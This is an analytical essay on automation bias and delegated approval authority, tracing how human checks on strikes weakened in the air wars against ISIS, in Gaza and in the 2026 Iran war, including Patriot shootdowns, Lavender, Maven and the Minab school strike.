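When software recommends decisions, the people approving them can develop *automation complacency*, which is watching a usually reliable machine too little, or *automation bias*, which is giving its advice too much weight. A biased approver may accept a bad recommendation or miss a danger because the software didn't flag it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they normally do for a manager who approves requests between meetings. They found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent bias.

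Too many warnings can be as bad as too few. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings in the studies they reviewed. Many overrides are sensible, such as when a patient has safely taken the same two drugs together for years. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed 19 warnings may dismiss the twentieth without reading it, and you can't tell from an override rate whether doctors read the warnings.

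Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower effect in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As a machine takes over more of the work, its human overseer gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, yet still has to step in when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to people who oversee AI agents, and add that newcomers may never develop the skill. According to a presentation on NASA's engineering training site, more automation brings larger benefits when it works and larger problems when it fails.

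A filter's effect on the approver depends on which requests it removes. Suppose one in every 1,000 requests is dangerous. If software clears 900 of the 999 safe ones, the approver sees one dangerous request in every 100, ten times the original rate. If software instead blocks 90% of dangerous requests, the approver sees one in about 10,000. Far fewer dangerous requests then reach the approver, but Wolfe's results suggest that the approver will miss a larger share of them.

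### Do these theories only explain accidents afterwards?

Rasmussen, Vaughan and Snook all worked backwards from disasters, which makes their theories look stronger than they are. Rasmussen observed that after any accident it is easy to find somebody who broke a formal rule by following established practice. It would also be easy in many organisations that never have an accident. Leveson and colleagues report that one official familiar with the Black Hawk investigations counted more than 130 mistakes. With that many to choose from, investigators can assemble several convincing explanations.

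The theories make testable predictions. If Rasmussen is right, people will use up an added safety margin, and the effect of a safety campaign will fade once the campaign stops. If Vaughan is right, each new limit will refer to the previous limit instead of the original one. Snook's theory implies that a check will decay fastest where the units it connects rarely need each other.

Vaughan's theory also implies that some hazards will not come to be accepted, and the NASA record supports this. During the same years in which managers accepted eroded seals and falling foam, they stopped launches, sometimes for months, over faults that could clearly destroy the shuttle, such as bad wiring. Approval loosened for damage that the shuttle kept surviving, which is a more specific claim than that standards slip under pressure. However, Vaughan and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board also drew this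 contrast after the accidents.

The loss of Columbia in February 2003 is the nearest thing to a test of Vaughan's explanation on events after her 1996 book. The shuttle broke apart on re-entry because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had been striking shuttles for years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance matter. After a large piece came off in October 2002, they gave the event a lower classification than earlier ones and kept flying.

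The resemblance is striking, but Vaughan had not predicted a second accident of this kind, and she worked on the staff of the board that drew the comparison. The board then warned that the conditions for another accident would remain unless NASA fixed its organisation. The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. NASA had made changes before those flights, so we can't tell from them whether the warning was wrong or NASA avoided another accident by acting on it.

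The organisational theories still lacked direct empirical tests in 2014, when Bisbey reviewed practical drift and found that all the information came from investigations after accidents. Yu and colleagues came closer to such a test by measuring code reviewers' approvals over time without starting from an accident, but they studied individual habits rather than organisations.

The claims about individual attention have much better support than the claims about drift. Caruso and colleagues found 62 usable comparisons of rare and common targets in 29 publications. In such experiments, the researchers set how often targets appear and know exactly how many targets people missed. An equivalent test of drift would record approval limits, review times and skipped steps in many organisations before anything went wrong, then check whether the organisations that had loosened most later had more accidents.

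## How did approval for American air strikes move down in Iraq and Syria?

The American air war against Islamic State (ISIS) produced no such records, but military officials later described several changes in how strikes were approved and roughly when each took effect. ISIS was a jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014. The United States and its allies began bombing it that August, mostly to support ground fighting by the Iraqi army and police and, in Syria, by a Kurdish-led militia called the Syrian Democratic Forces.

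### How a request became a strike

A *strike cell* is an operations centre that brings together drone video, intelligence, aircraft and artillery. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who directed strikes himself, described the requirements in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). They amount to four steps:

1. The team makes a *positive identification*, which means establishing that the target is an enemy.
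2. It confirms that the rules of engagement allow a strike.
3. It works out the danger to civilians and reduces it, for example by choosing a smaller bomb.
4. The commander who holds target engagement authority approves or refuses.

A military lawyer advises that commander on whether the target is lawful, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on Civilian Casualty Policy* (2019).

The third step also determines how senior the approver must be. Staff produce a *collateral damage estimate* from computer models, past strikes and field tests. Targets with higher expected harm are assigned higher levels, which require stricter precautions and eventually a higher-ranking approver. The exact levels are secret. According to *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (Waldman and Paradis, 2022), the system aims to keep the risk of collateral damage below 10%, or below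 1% for critical infrastructure.

In spring 2016, six defence officials gave Military Times examples of "non-combatant values", the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. An ISIS machine gun in empty desert had a value of zero, and parts of the Iraqi city of Ramadi had a value of 10 or more. A value could apply to a single city block for a few hours. The riskiest strikes needed White House approval.

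Until autumn 2015, commanders accepted civilian deaths only in very limited cases. By the following spring, they allowed up to 10 in several areas. But the limit for some targets had been as high as 26 in Iraq during the troop surge that began in 2007, and it was nine in Afghanistan in 2010. The limits have gone down as well as up, and the air war against ISIS began with unusually strict ones.

How much checking a strike received also depended on its type:

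| Type of strike | Time to prepare | Checks beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate (planned) | Normally at least 24 hours, often days | The full targeting process |
| Dynamic (a fleeting or urgent target) | Sometimes minutes | A shortened version, sometimes without a lawyer on the individual decision |
| Self-defence | Almost none | The standing rules of engagement, without the targeting process |

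Deliberate strikes typically hit targets that would stay in place, such as a bank in Mosul, while dynamic strikes hit fleeting ones, such as a gunman firing from a rooftop. Most strikes in Iraq and Syria were already dynamic by spring 2016. In the battle for Mosul, approval of a deliberate strike could take six to eight weeks, according to *What the Battle for Mosul Teaches the Force*, an Army review by the Mosul Study Group.

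### From Florida to the front line

At first, the head of US Central Command in Florida decided on nearly every strike that endangered civilians. Soon after the bombing spread to Syria in September 2014, officers identified seven buildings that ISIS used as its headquarters in Raqqa, but did not strike them because civilians were too close. In May 2015, an American pilot complained anonymously in The New York Times about being unable to get authority to attack. The Intercept (2015) criticised the article for leaving out the many hundreds of civilians whom the bombing had probably killed.

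The first big change came in autumn 2015, soon after Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland took command of the campaign. Over about six months, Central Command passed more approvals to him. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reports that MacFarland or his deputy could now accept the risk to civilians in strikes that had previously needed the four-star commander's agreement. Colonel Steve Warren, the campaign's spokesman, told Military Times that officers of even lower rank could decide in some cases, depending on how many civilians were at risk. The most complex and dangerous strikes might still go to Central Command's headquarters in Florida.

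The next step came in March 2016, when authority to call for fire in support of Iraqi troops went to colonels, lieutenant colonels and, in at least one case, a captain near the front (Vergun, 2017, *Task force commander recalls assisting Iraqi troops in drive on Mosul*).

Iraqi forces began their attack on Mosul that October and were soon stuck in street fighting with heavy losses. On 26 December 2016 MacFarland's successor, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, issued a directive that sent more advisers forward with Iraqi units, and a second directive followed a few weeks later. The Associated Press reported in *US changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (CFJC Today, 2017) that the campaign's new spokesman, Colonel John Dorrian, confirmed some troops could now call in air strikes "without going through a strike cell".

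The reporters saw the new system in use in a village house south of Mosul. An Iraqi general called Lieutenant Colonel James Browning, his American adviser, to say that his men were under mortar fire. Browning called colleagues at another forward base and asked them to find the mortar with aerial surveillance and destroy it. He said that a few months earlier the request would have gone through "a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad".

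Accounts differ on how much authority the December directive delegated. The Washington Times (2017) reported that it essentially let lower-level commanders authorise strikes that had needed approval from Townsend or another senior leader. Dorrian described only a shorter process for calling in strikes. Senior officers still approved some targets. In early 2017 a captain at the coalition's land headquarters told U.S. Central Command that staff still took each prepared target to a two-star general.

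The officials' main reason was speed. Warren pointed out that requests no longer had to travel to Florida. Military Times gave the example of a senior militant driving along an open road, who might be in view only briefly, so a request to strike him could expire while it waited in a crowded queue. Familiarity was another reason, as with strikes on oil trucks, which headquarters no longer needed to review. Dorrian said the December change made support more responsive while keeping "a very high level of precision".

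Townsend also argued that speed could protect civilians. He told TIME that when two sides spend three days firing explosives across a street, casualties rise among both soldiers and civilians, so the front line had to keep moving. Iraqi forces advanced faster after the December directive, and their losses were relatively low in the first days of the attack on western Mosul. Townsend was also under pressure to finish, and repeatedly said he wanted the battles for Mosul and Raqqa over within six months.

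Besides delegation, another possible answer to the delay was to plan deliberate strikes faster. The Mosul Study Group recommended this, expecting it to match weapons to targets better and use fewer munitions. Faster planning would have directly addressed the six-to-eight-week wait, but it would not have helped Browning's Iraqi partners under mortar fire.

### The Mosul strike of 17 March 2017

Less than three months after the December directive, an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a house in the al-Jadida district of western Mosul. The targets were two ISIS snipers on the top floor. The whole house collapsed, killing at least 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors and four more in a building nearby.

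Townsend said at the end of that month that the coalition "probably had a role" in the deaths. The military inquiry confirmed that the coalition had dropped the bomb but blamed ISIS for the scale of the disaster. The investigators reasoned that a bomb of that size should not have destroyed the house, and concluded that it had set off explosives ISIS had packed inside. They also found that nobody involved had seen civilians enter. The investigators belonged to the organisation they were investigating, and their leader, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, was the coalition's senior officer for air operations in Iraq and Syria.

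The approval had taken minutes. ISIS was attacking Iraqi troops, and bad weather had prevented the coalition from watching the house for long. "In those cases we trust our battlefield commanders, and advisors, and our partners forward," Townsend told TIME.

It is hard to know whether a more senior approver would have refused. A general in Florida would have seen the same brief video and been told about the same two snipers. The old procedure's slowness might still have saved the people in the house if the weather had cleared or the snipers had moved on while the request waited. But Iraqi soldiers might equally have died because of the delay.

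The coalition afterwards changed what its staff looked for. They began to notice signs they could have seen before, such as ISIS fighters herding people into buildings, boarding up windows and welding doors shut. Townsend said the coalition then avoided striking those places, but he described no change in who approved strikes.

### How self-defence became a second route

Delegation changed who could approve a strike under the targeting process, but strikes in self-defense could avoid most of that process without any delegation. Under the standing rules of engagement, American forces have an inherent right to defend themselves against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent", which means an imminent threat of attack. The rules can also extend that protection to designated allies, such as the Iraqi army and the Syrian Democratic Forces.

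The self-defence exception is meant for situations like the one at Deir al-Zour in Syria in 2018, when about 40 American special operations troops faced some 500 attackers. The troops called in aircraft, won overnight and lost nobody. Waldman and Paradis consider this a proper use of self-defence because the Americans had seen the threat for themselves. The requests also appear to have gone through the air operations centre in Qatar, so the lighter procedure did not necessarily exclude headquarters.

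The people who want a strike also decide what type it is, which weakens the approval rules. They may wait weeks if they call the target deliberate, but can fire almost at once if they call the strike self-defence. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), a New York Times investigation found that a secret American strike cell called Talon Anvil habitually used the self-defence label.

Talon Anvil worked from 2014 to 2019, at times with fewer than 20 people, and its core came from Delta Force, an elite Army unit. In Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*, Dave Philipps, one of the Times reporters, estimated that the cell launched 80% or 90% of the strikes in a campaign that used about 112,000 bombs and missiles. By his account, commanders with target engagement authority too often said no or told the cell to wait, so it began to label most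 of its strikes self-defence, including some far behind the front line.

The senior person on shift was often a sergeant. The operators knew combat well but had little training in running an air campaign, and Philipps said they typically stayed for about three months. His sources could sometimes tell from a cluster of bad strikes that a new team had arrived. Delegation is easiest to defend when the lower level knows more than the higher one, but here the people with the most relevant experience kept leaving.

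In one example from March 2017, in the farming village of Karama, Talon Anvil told the drone crew that it wanted to use every weapon on board that day. The crew saw no movement at the suspected ISIS command post and picked up no enemy radios or phones, and the wider team wanted to wait a few hours. Talon Anvil ordered the crew to drop a 500-pound bomb immediately. Women and children stumbled out of the ruins, and the team counted more than two dozen people dead or seriously injured. When the Times gave Central Command the date and place, Central Command replied that no such incident had happened.

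Waldman and Paradis describe another case from 2017, at the Tabqa Dam on the Euphrates. The dam was reportedly on a no-strike list, and analysts had advised using only low-yield weapons near it. Special operations troops nevertheless had a bomber drop three 2,000-pound bombs on it, reportedly to defend partner forces. The damage was so serious that the warring sides paused the fighting so that engineers could prevent a flood. The strike surprised staff at the operations centre in Qatar, which was supposed to be directing the air war.

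Several current and former senior special operations officers denied a widespread pattern of carelessness in Talon Anvil. Bryant argued that self-defence has no fixed distance limit from the front, since an artillery piece several miles away can still be about to fire. He also insisted that a senior commander oversaw every strike cell and that sergeants never had final approval authority.

His point about sergeants and the Times's account may both be accurate. A commander can hold formal authority while a sergeant on the night shift has the drone video, chooses the target and picks the label. The sergeant then has real authority, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts when a superior seldom has the information needed to object.

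One Air Force officer told the Times that self-defence accounted for about 80% of American sorties by late 2018. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show how many strikes were mislabelled, because by then the air force was mainly supporting allies in close combat. The evidence of mislabelling comes from four anonymous officials who dealt with the cell on hundreds of strikes. Their detailed accounts make it hard to dismiss the practice as a few isolated mistakes, but nobody outside the military can count the cases because the records are secret.

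### What RAND found in Raqqa

The Syrian Democratic Forces attacked Raqqa, ISIS's self-declared capital, in June 2017 and had captured it by October. RAND, an American research organisation, later examined the battle in a study for the Pentagon. CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians* gives RAND's main figures as up to 1,600 civilian casualties and 60% to 80% of the city left uninhabitable. American forces carried out about 95% of the air strikes and fired all the artillery, according to Tritten (2022) in *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’*.

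Military Times (2022) reported that RAND found the Pentagon had followed its own policies, which are stricter than the law of war. RAND attributed much of the harm to decisions made long before any single strike. Commanders surrounded the city to shorten the campaign, which trapped civilians inside with ISIS. They also kept the number of American ground troops low, which protected those troops but left the people ordering strikes with little reliable information about who was in a building.

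The self-defence strikes made that shortage worse. The coalition carried them out for the Syrian Democratic Forces at short notice and with limited intelligence. It had given those partners no systematic training in protecting civilians beyond a one-hour session on the law of war. In Raqqa, the Americans approving strikes often weren't near the front and depended on what their partners told them, so the usual argument for letting people near the front decide, that they can see more, often didn't apply.

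### Did delegation cause more civilian deaths?

When the 2015 and 2016 delegations became public, Warren said that they did "not translate to more civilian casualties". After the Mosul strike, Townsend called the December changes "relatively minor adjustments" and denied that they had caused the rise in deaths. In August 2017 he told TIME that greater authority had let his forces fight "in a more aggressive manner", though he could not say that it had significantly changed how they worked.

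The best official support for the commanders is a study of American air and artillery strikes from 2015 to 2017, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered in late 2017. Bryant quotes its finding that delegating target engagement authority "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties". The Soufan Center summarises the finding more cautiously, saying delegation was not a major factor. But Just Security points to a footnote saying the study did not try to explain why civilian casualties had risen. The Pentagon also blacked out the section on cities before releasing the study, so outsiders can't see how it dealt with the most obvious rival explanation.

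That rival explanation is strong, because civilian deaths would probably have risen in 2017 even if every strike request had still gone to Florida. The attack on western Mosul began on 19 February 2017, eight weeks after the December directive. The Mosul Study Group called the battle the first sustained urban operation involving American forces since Hue, in Vietnam, in 1968. ISIS held civilians in the buildings it fought from. Bombing increased too, from just under 5,700 bombs in November and December to about 7,000 in January and February. In Raqqa that August, a bomb, missile or shell landed every eight minutes on average, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths.

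The word "directly" in the official finding also leaves room for an indirect effect. Suppose troops request 1,000 strikes a month, 400 requests expire while a distant general considers them, and 12 of the 600 strikes that go ahead, or 2%, kill a civilian. If a local commander is just as careful but only 100 requests expire, 900 strikes go ahead and 18 kill a civilian. An investigator who examined those strikes one by one would find no loss of care, even though delegation had raised the number that killed civilians by half. On Townsend's argument, the extra strikes might offset some of this harm by ending a stalemate sooner and saving other civilians.

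Deaths per strike would be a better guide to the quality of approval than total deaths. Larry Lewis, a civilian casualty expert and former Pentagon adviser, found that the casualty rate in Syria rose every year that Talon Anvil operated there and was about ten times the rate in similar operations in Afghanistan. More bombing alone can't explain a rising rate, but denser cities or the shortage of American troops on the ground could. Waldman and Paradis suggest the troop shortage as a reason for the gap between Syria and Afghanistan.

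The official counts of civilian casualties are unreliable. By spring 2016, the Pentagon had acknowledged only 26 civilian casualties after more than 40,000 bombs had been dropped, and a senior defence official told Military Times that the true figure was almost certainly higher. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) found that civilian harm is inherently hard to detect in an air campaign, especially inside buildings. Reports from outside the military accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017.

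Misidentification is particularly easy to miss. The Joint Chiefs' study relied on interviews and concluded that the procedures for positive identification did not add to the danger. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations*, two members of the study group disagreed, arguing that someone who has mistaken a civilian for a fighter usually doesn't know it and so can't report it in an interview.

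The records are also worst for the strikes that needed the least approval. Waldman and Paradis note that RAND found the office tracking civilian harm received much less video of self-defence strikes than of planned ones. Two of the Times's sources said that Talon Anvil's members sometimes turned drone cameras away at the moment of impact. A comparison based on official records could therefore make self-defence strikes look safer than they were.

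The public evidence dates the delegations and shows that bombing and reported deaths rose. But it can't separate the effect of a more junior approver from the effects of denser neighbourhoods, heavier fighting and less reliable information, because these all changed within weeks of one another. Separating them would take a record of who approved each strike, under which label, after how much observation and in what kind of neighbourhood, and an independent check of who died. Strikes would also have to be matched by urgency, because the most urgent requests would tend to go to the nearest approver.

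McNerney and colleagues recommended that the Pentagon build a system to collect and store data on civilian harm. The Pentagon started one, but the Department of War Inspector General (2026) found that parts of the department had stopped paying for it after officials proposed major changes to the civilian-protection programme in February 2025.

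## What happens to approval when machines set the pace of war?

Officers in Iraq and Syria usually had at least a few minutes to decide on an urgent strike, but an incoming missile can leave an officer only seconds. Targeting software can propose so many targets that nobody senior has time to study each one, even when the targets are fixed, such as command posts, and the decisions could wait.

### When there is no time to ask

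A missile flying at one kilometre a second covers its last 60 kilometres in a minute. The approver in the earlier queue, who took ten minutes on average, would answer fewer than one request in ten within that minute, even with no other requests waiting. An approver who averaged one minute would still be too late for more than a third of requests. That minute also has to cover spotting the missile, passing on the request and launching an interceptor.

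Somebody therefore has to approve firing before the missile appears. A commander can switch a weapon to a mode in which it fires at whatever its software classifies as a threat, or headquarters can tell a local commander in advance to use their own judgement. Both are standing permissions, because they cover shots at objects that nobody has seen yet. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows for this by exempting some supervised defensive systems from its senior review.

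Someone who gives permission in advance has plenty of time to think but has to guess what the future cases will look like. If the guess is wrong, the people on the spot may not have time to correct it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies an object and the crew decides whether to launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything it has classified as a threat unless the crew stops it. An officer who selects automatic mode therefore approves in advance every launch the software later initiates.

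Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as a radar-seeking missile. The Tornado's identification signal did not get through. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile.

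Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the second shootdown in his book *Army of None* (2018). By his account, an officer ordered the launchers made ready in case they were needed. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, although nobody had ordered it to fire.

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles was a success, since the batteries had engaged all nine that threatened them. It blamed the shootdowns on three weaknesses: the electronic identification of friendly aircraft worked badly, the batteries had a poor picture of what else was in the air, and the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. The board noted that exercises had exposed the identification problem many times and was puzzled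 that nobody had fixed it.

Designers had built those procedures for heavy missile attacks, so the automatic mode was a standing permission meant for conditions unlike those in Iraq. There, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while the Patriots faced nine missiles. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would point at friendly aircraft. In a war with 900 missiles and few aircraft, the same software's alarms would almost always be right.

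The board recommended giving crews more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. The training matters at least as much as the control. The crew that shot down the Tornado decided to launch the missile themselves, but they had a minute to decide, the computer had classified the aircraft as a missile, and they had been trained to trust the computer. Their approval added little protection compared with the automatic mode.

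### More discretion against drones

On 8 December 2025, the US Secretary of War signed new guidance on drones that threaten military sites inside the United States. It replaced about ten older memos, according to the Department of War's *Fact Sheet* on the policy. Commanders may now act against drones beyond a base's fence. Unauthorised surveillance counts as a threat, and more officials can decide which sites and equipment qualify for protection. The department deliberately left out "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" and gave commanders 60 days to write procedures for their own bases.

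The case for the change is strong. A drone flying at 20 metres a second crosses a kilometre in 50 seconds, and a commander who spends that time working out which of ten memos applies loses the chance to act. A commander who can respond only at the fence also has very little time. The department's stated reason was "We cannot wait for an incident".

But a base at home may face a version of the Patriot's problem in Iraq, because most of the drones near it probably belong to hobbyists and businesses. The wider definition of a threat brings more of them within a commander's authority. Loose criteria also make mistakes harder to identify afterwards. An auditor can check whether a drone crossed a fixed line, but would find it much harder to show that a commander misjudged the "totality of circumstances", the guidance's phrase for everything known at the time. Commanders could restore some precision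 by writing specific conditions into the local procedures, though neighbouring bases might then treat the same drone differently.

### The Israeli order of 7 October 2023

Hamas-led gunmen attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 250 hostages. Within hours, the Israeli military gave mid-ranking officers the authority to approve strikes on a wide range of military targets even where up to 20 civilians might die. The New York Times revealed the order in December 2024 after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select and vet targets. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarises the Times' findings.

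The order let officers strike an ordinary militant at home among relatives and neighbours. Previously, they could strike only when the militant was alone outside. Strikes that risked more civilians still needed approval from further up, and on a few occasions the high command approved strikes it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians. The hierarchy of approvals stayed in place, but each rank could now accept far more harm.

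The military also removed its limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger in a day. A limit on each strike doesn't cap the daily total. If ten officers each approve five strikes in a day, and each strike risks 20 civilians, they endanger 1,000 people without any officer exceeding their authority or anyone more senior having to approve the total.

A limit of 20 also depends on somebody counting the civilians. The Times found that officers often used a crude statistical model, based mainly on estimates of mobile phone use, instead of watching the building itself. Suppose phone data suggest that half of a district's people have left, so the estimate for a block of flats where 36 people live is 18. A mid-ranking officer can approve the strike. If nobody in that block has left, the strike endangers 36 people and should have gone to someone more senior. An estimate that is too low understates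 the harm and can also keep the decision at a lower rank.

The military told the Times that its forces had always acted lawfully, but acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack. It began tightening the rules in November 2023, and halved the number of civilians that officers could risk in a strike on a low-level target. The rules remained far more permissive than before the war.

Airwars counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. Its previous highest count for a similar period anywhere in the world was just over a fifth of that, according to the Times article quoted in Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. The order very likely contributed, since it permitted such strikes. But Israel was also hitting nearly 480 targets a day, and that much bombing in a crowded territory would have produced more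 of these strikes even under the old rules.

### Twenty seconds for each name

Before the war, Israel's air force ran out of targets worth hitting when it struck 100 to 200 a day, according to the Israeli magazine +972, cited in Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026). The Gospel, a system that analyses buildings and terrain, found new targets much faster. Another system, Lavender, held information on thousands of Palestinians and marked some of them as suspected militants. Checking targets then became slower than finding them.

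Intelligence officers reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds verifying a target before authorising a strike. Harding's *AI at war in Iran* also quotes Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the think tank Chatham House, as saying that Lavender made errors in 10% of cases. Both figures come from +972's April 2024 report, which relied on anonymous intelligence officers. The officers said that the 20 seconds went mainly on confirming that the target was a man, and that the army had approved wide use of Lavender after checking a sample and finding it 90% accurate.

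At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 names an hour, of which about 18 would be wrong at that error rate. In the baggage-screening experiments, people missed dangerous items partly because they rarely saw one, but errors in one case out of ten are common enough for an attentive reviewer to find if the check can reveal them. Checking only that someone is a man can't show whether he belongs to Hamas.

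The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process", a statement repeated in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. That directive could easily have been in force while checks took 20 seconds, just as the invented company's payments policy stayed in place while the time spent reading shrank. Nobody outside the army can say how often the checks were that short, because the army has not published records of them.

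### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Airwars compared the first days with earlier campaigns and found that, by a cautious estimate, the two countries together were hitting about 1,000 targets a day. The daily averages in the table are each total divided by the number of days.

| Campaign | Targets hit | Period | Average per day |
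|---|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition against ISIS, from 2014 | Just over 3,000 | First six months | About 17 |
| United States in Yemen, 2025 | More than 1,000 | 52 days | About 20 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2023 | 11,000 | First 23 days or so | About 480 |
| United States in Iran, 2026 | More than 2,000 | First four days | About 500 |
| United States in Iran, 2026 | More than 13,000 | First 38 days | About 340 |

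The totals come from the governments' own announcements, and armed forces don't all count targets the same way. Iran also had many more fixed military sites than ISIS or the Houthis in Yemen, so planners would have found more targets there whatever technology they used. Even so, the American rate in the first four days was about 25 times the rate in Yemen a year earlier. Harding reports 5,500 American strikes in the first 11 days, again about 500 a day.

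American planners used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to sort through drone footage. In late 2024 the system gained Claude, Anthropic's language model, which summarises intelligence reports. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, draws on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, to explain what it does. The work goes roughly like this:

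1. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
2. It lists possible targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and ranks them by strategic importance.
3. For a chosen target, it finds the unit in the best position to attack and suggests a weapon and a direction of attack.
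4. A commander selects the target and the plan by clicking on a screen.
5. After the attack, Maven goes through the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

Software speeds up every step except the commander's judgement in the fourth. Reviewing 500 targets a day at ten minutes each would take 83 hours, more than ten people could manage in eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person could finish in under three hours. Planners had examined many of the Iranian targets before the war, so the reviews did not all have to happen on the day of the strike. The Pentagon has not said how long they took. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, told Harding that he expected American officers to be more involved than those in the 20-second reviews reported from Gaza.

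Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI had cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His statement is about formal authority, and it would be true whether a general studied each target for an hour or approved a screenful at a time. In the second case, real authority would lie with the people and software that had prepared the list.

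Maven could strengthen a commander's real authority. According to Stanley, it replaced eight or nine separate systems, so a commander can see more of the evidence in one place and could use the time saved to examine each target more closely. Bloom and colleagues' findings on company networks also suggest that better connections can keep decisions at the top. But the high number of strikes suggests that the military used much of the time saved to attack more targets. Amaral worried that approval could become "a mere formality" as people came to rely on the machine's output.

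### How a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school's building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images showed that by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance.

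Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died. The prosecutor in Minab later gave a total of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

The base was the kind of target that should have been checked most carefully, because it could not move and the Americans had known about it for years. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure, as explained by former officers. Central Command maintains a list of targets in Iran, which analysts have built up over decades and military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for one at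 Minab.

The Washington Post (2026) found that the school building was on an American target list. The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to the inquiry's preliminary findings, officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The military also missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Defense Intelligence Agency was late in moving from an old targeting database to a new one.

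The software that officers use to prepare targets had built-in warnings that the information was old, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Three people told CNN that senior officers received messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", Common Dreams reports. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", because they were in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

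Critics of delegation in Iraq and Syria could argue that a more senior officer might have refused a bad strike. At Minab, the approvers were senior, had a warning, and could have ordered another look. Their rank didn't protect anyone because the examination that should have come with it didn't happen. Seniority may even have made it harder to wait, since the people who run a campaign also answer to the White House for its progress.

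The time pressure at Minab also differed from that on a Patriot crew, whose deadline depends on the missile's speed. The United States chose the day the war began, and the school was not going to move. Commanders did have reasons not to wait, since they wanted to strike many sites at once by surprise, and ships and officers might have been gone by the time of a later attack. But getting new satellite images of one building could hardly have delayed the war. Albergotti points out that a simple internet search might have been enough to identify the school, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

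Checking every flagged target would have been a bigger job. If 2,000 entries carried a warning and an analyst needed half an hour for each, the check would have taken 1,000 hours. For a team of 50, that is 20 hours each, or under three working days.

The warnings may also have been too common to have much effect. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, noted that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than ten years old. If so, the warning about the school looked like many others, and commanders were in much the same position as the doctors who dismiss most drug alerts. But CNN's sources say that commanders understood the warnings and decided not to wait, which suggests a deliberate choice rather than habit.

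### Was artificial intelligence to blame?

Officials told The New York Times in March that the mistake was human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources agreed, saying the military used AI mainly to find moving or unknown targets, while people had put the Minab base on the list long before. On this view, more automation might have saved the school, because software is good at spotting a new wall or entrance in a series of satellite pictures.

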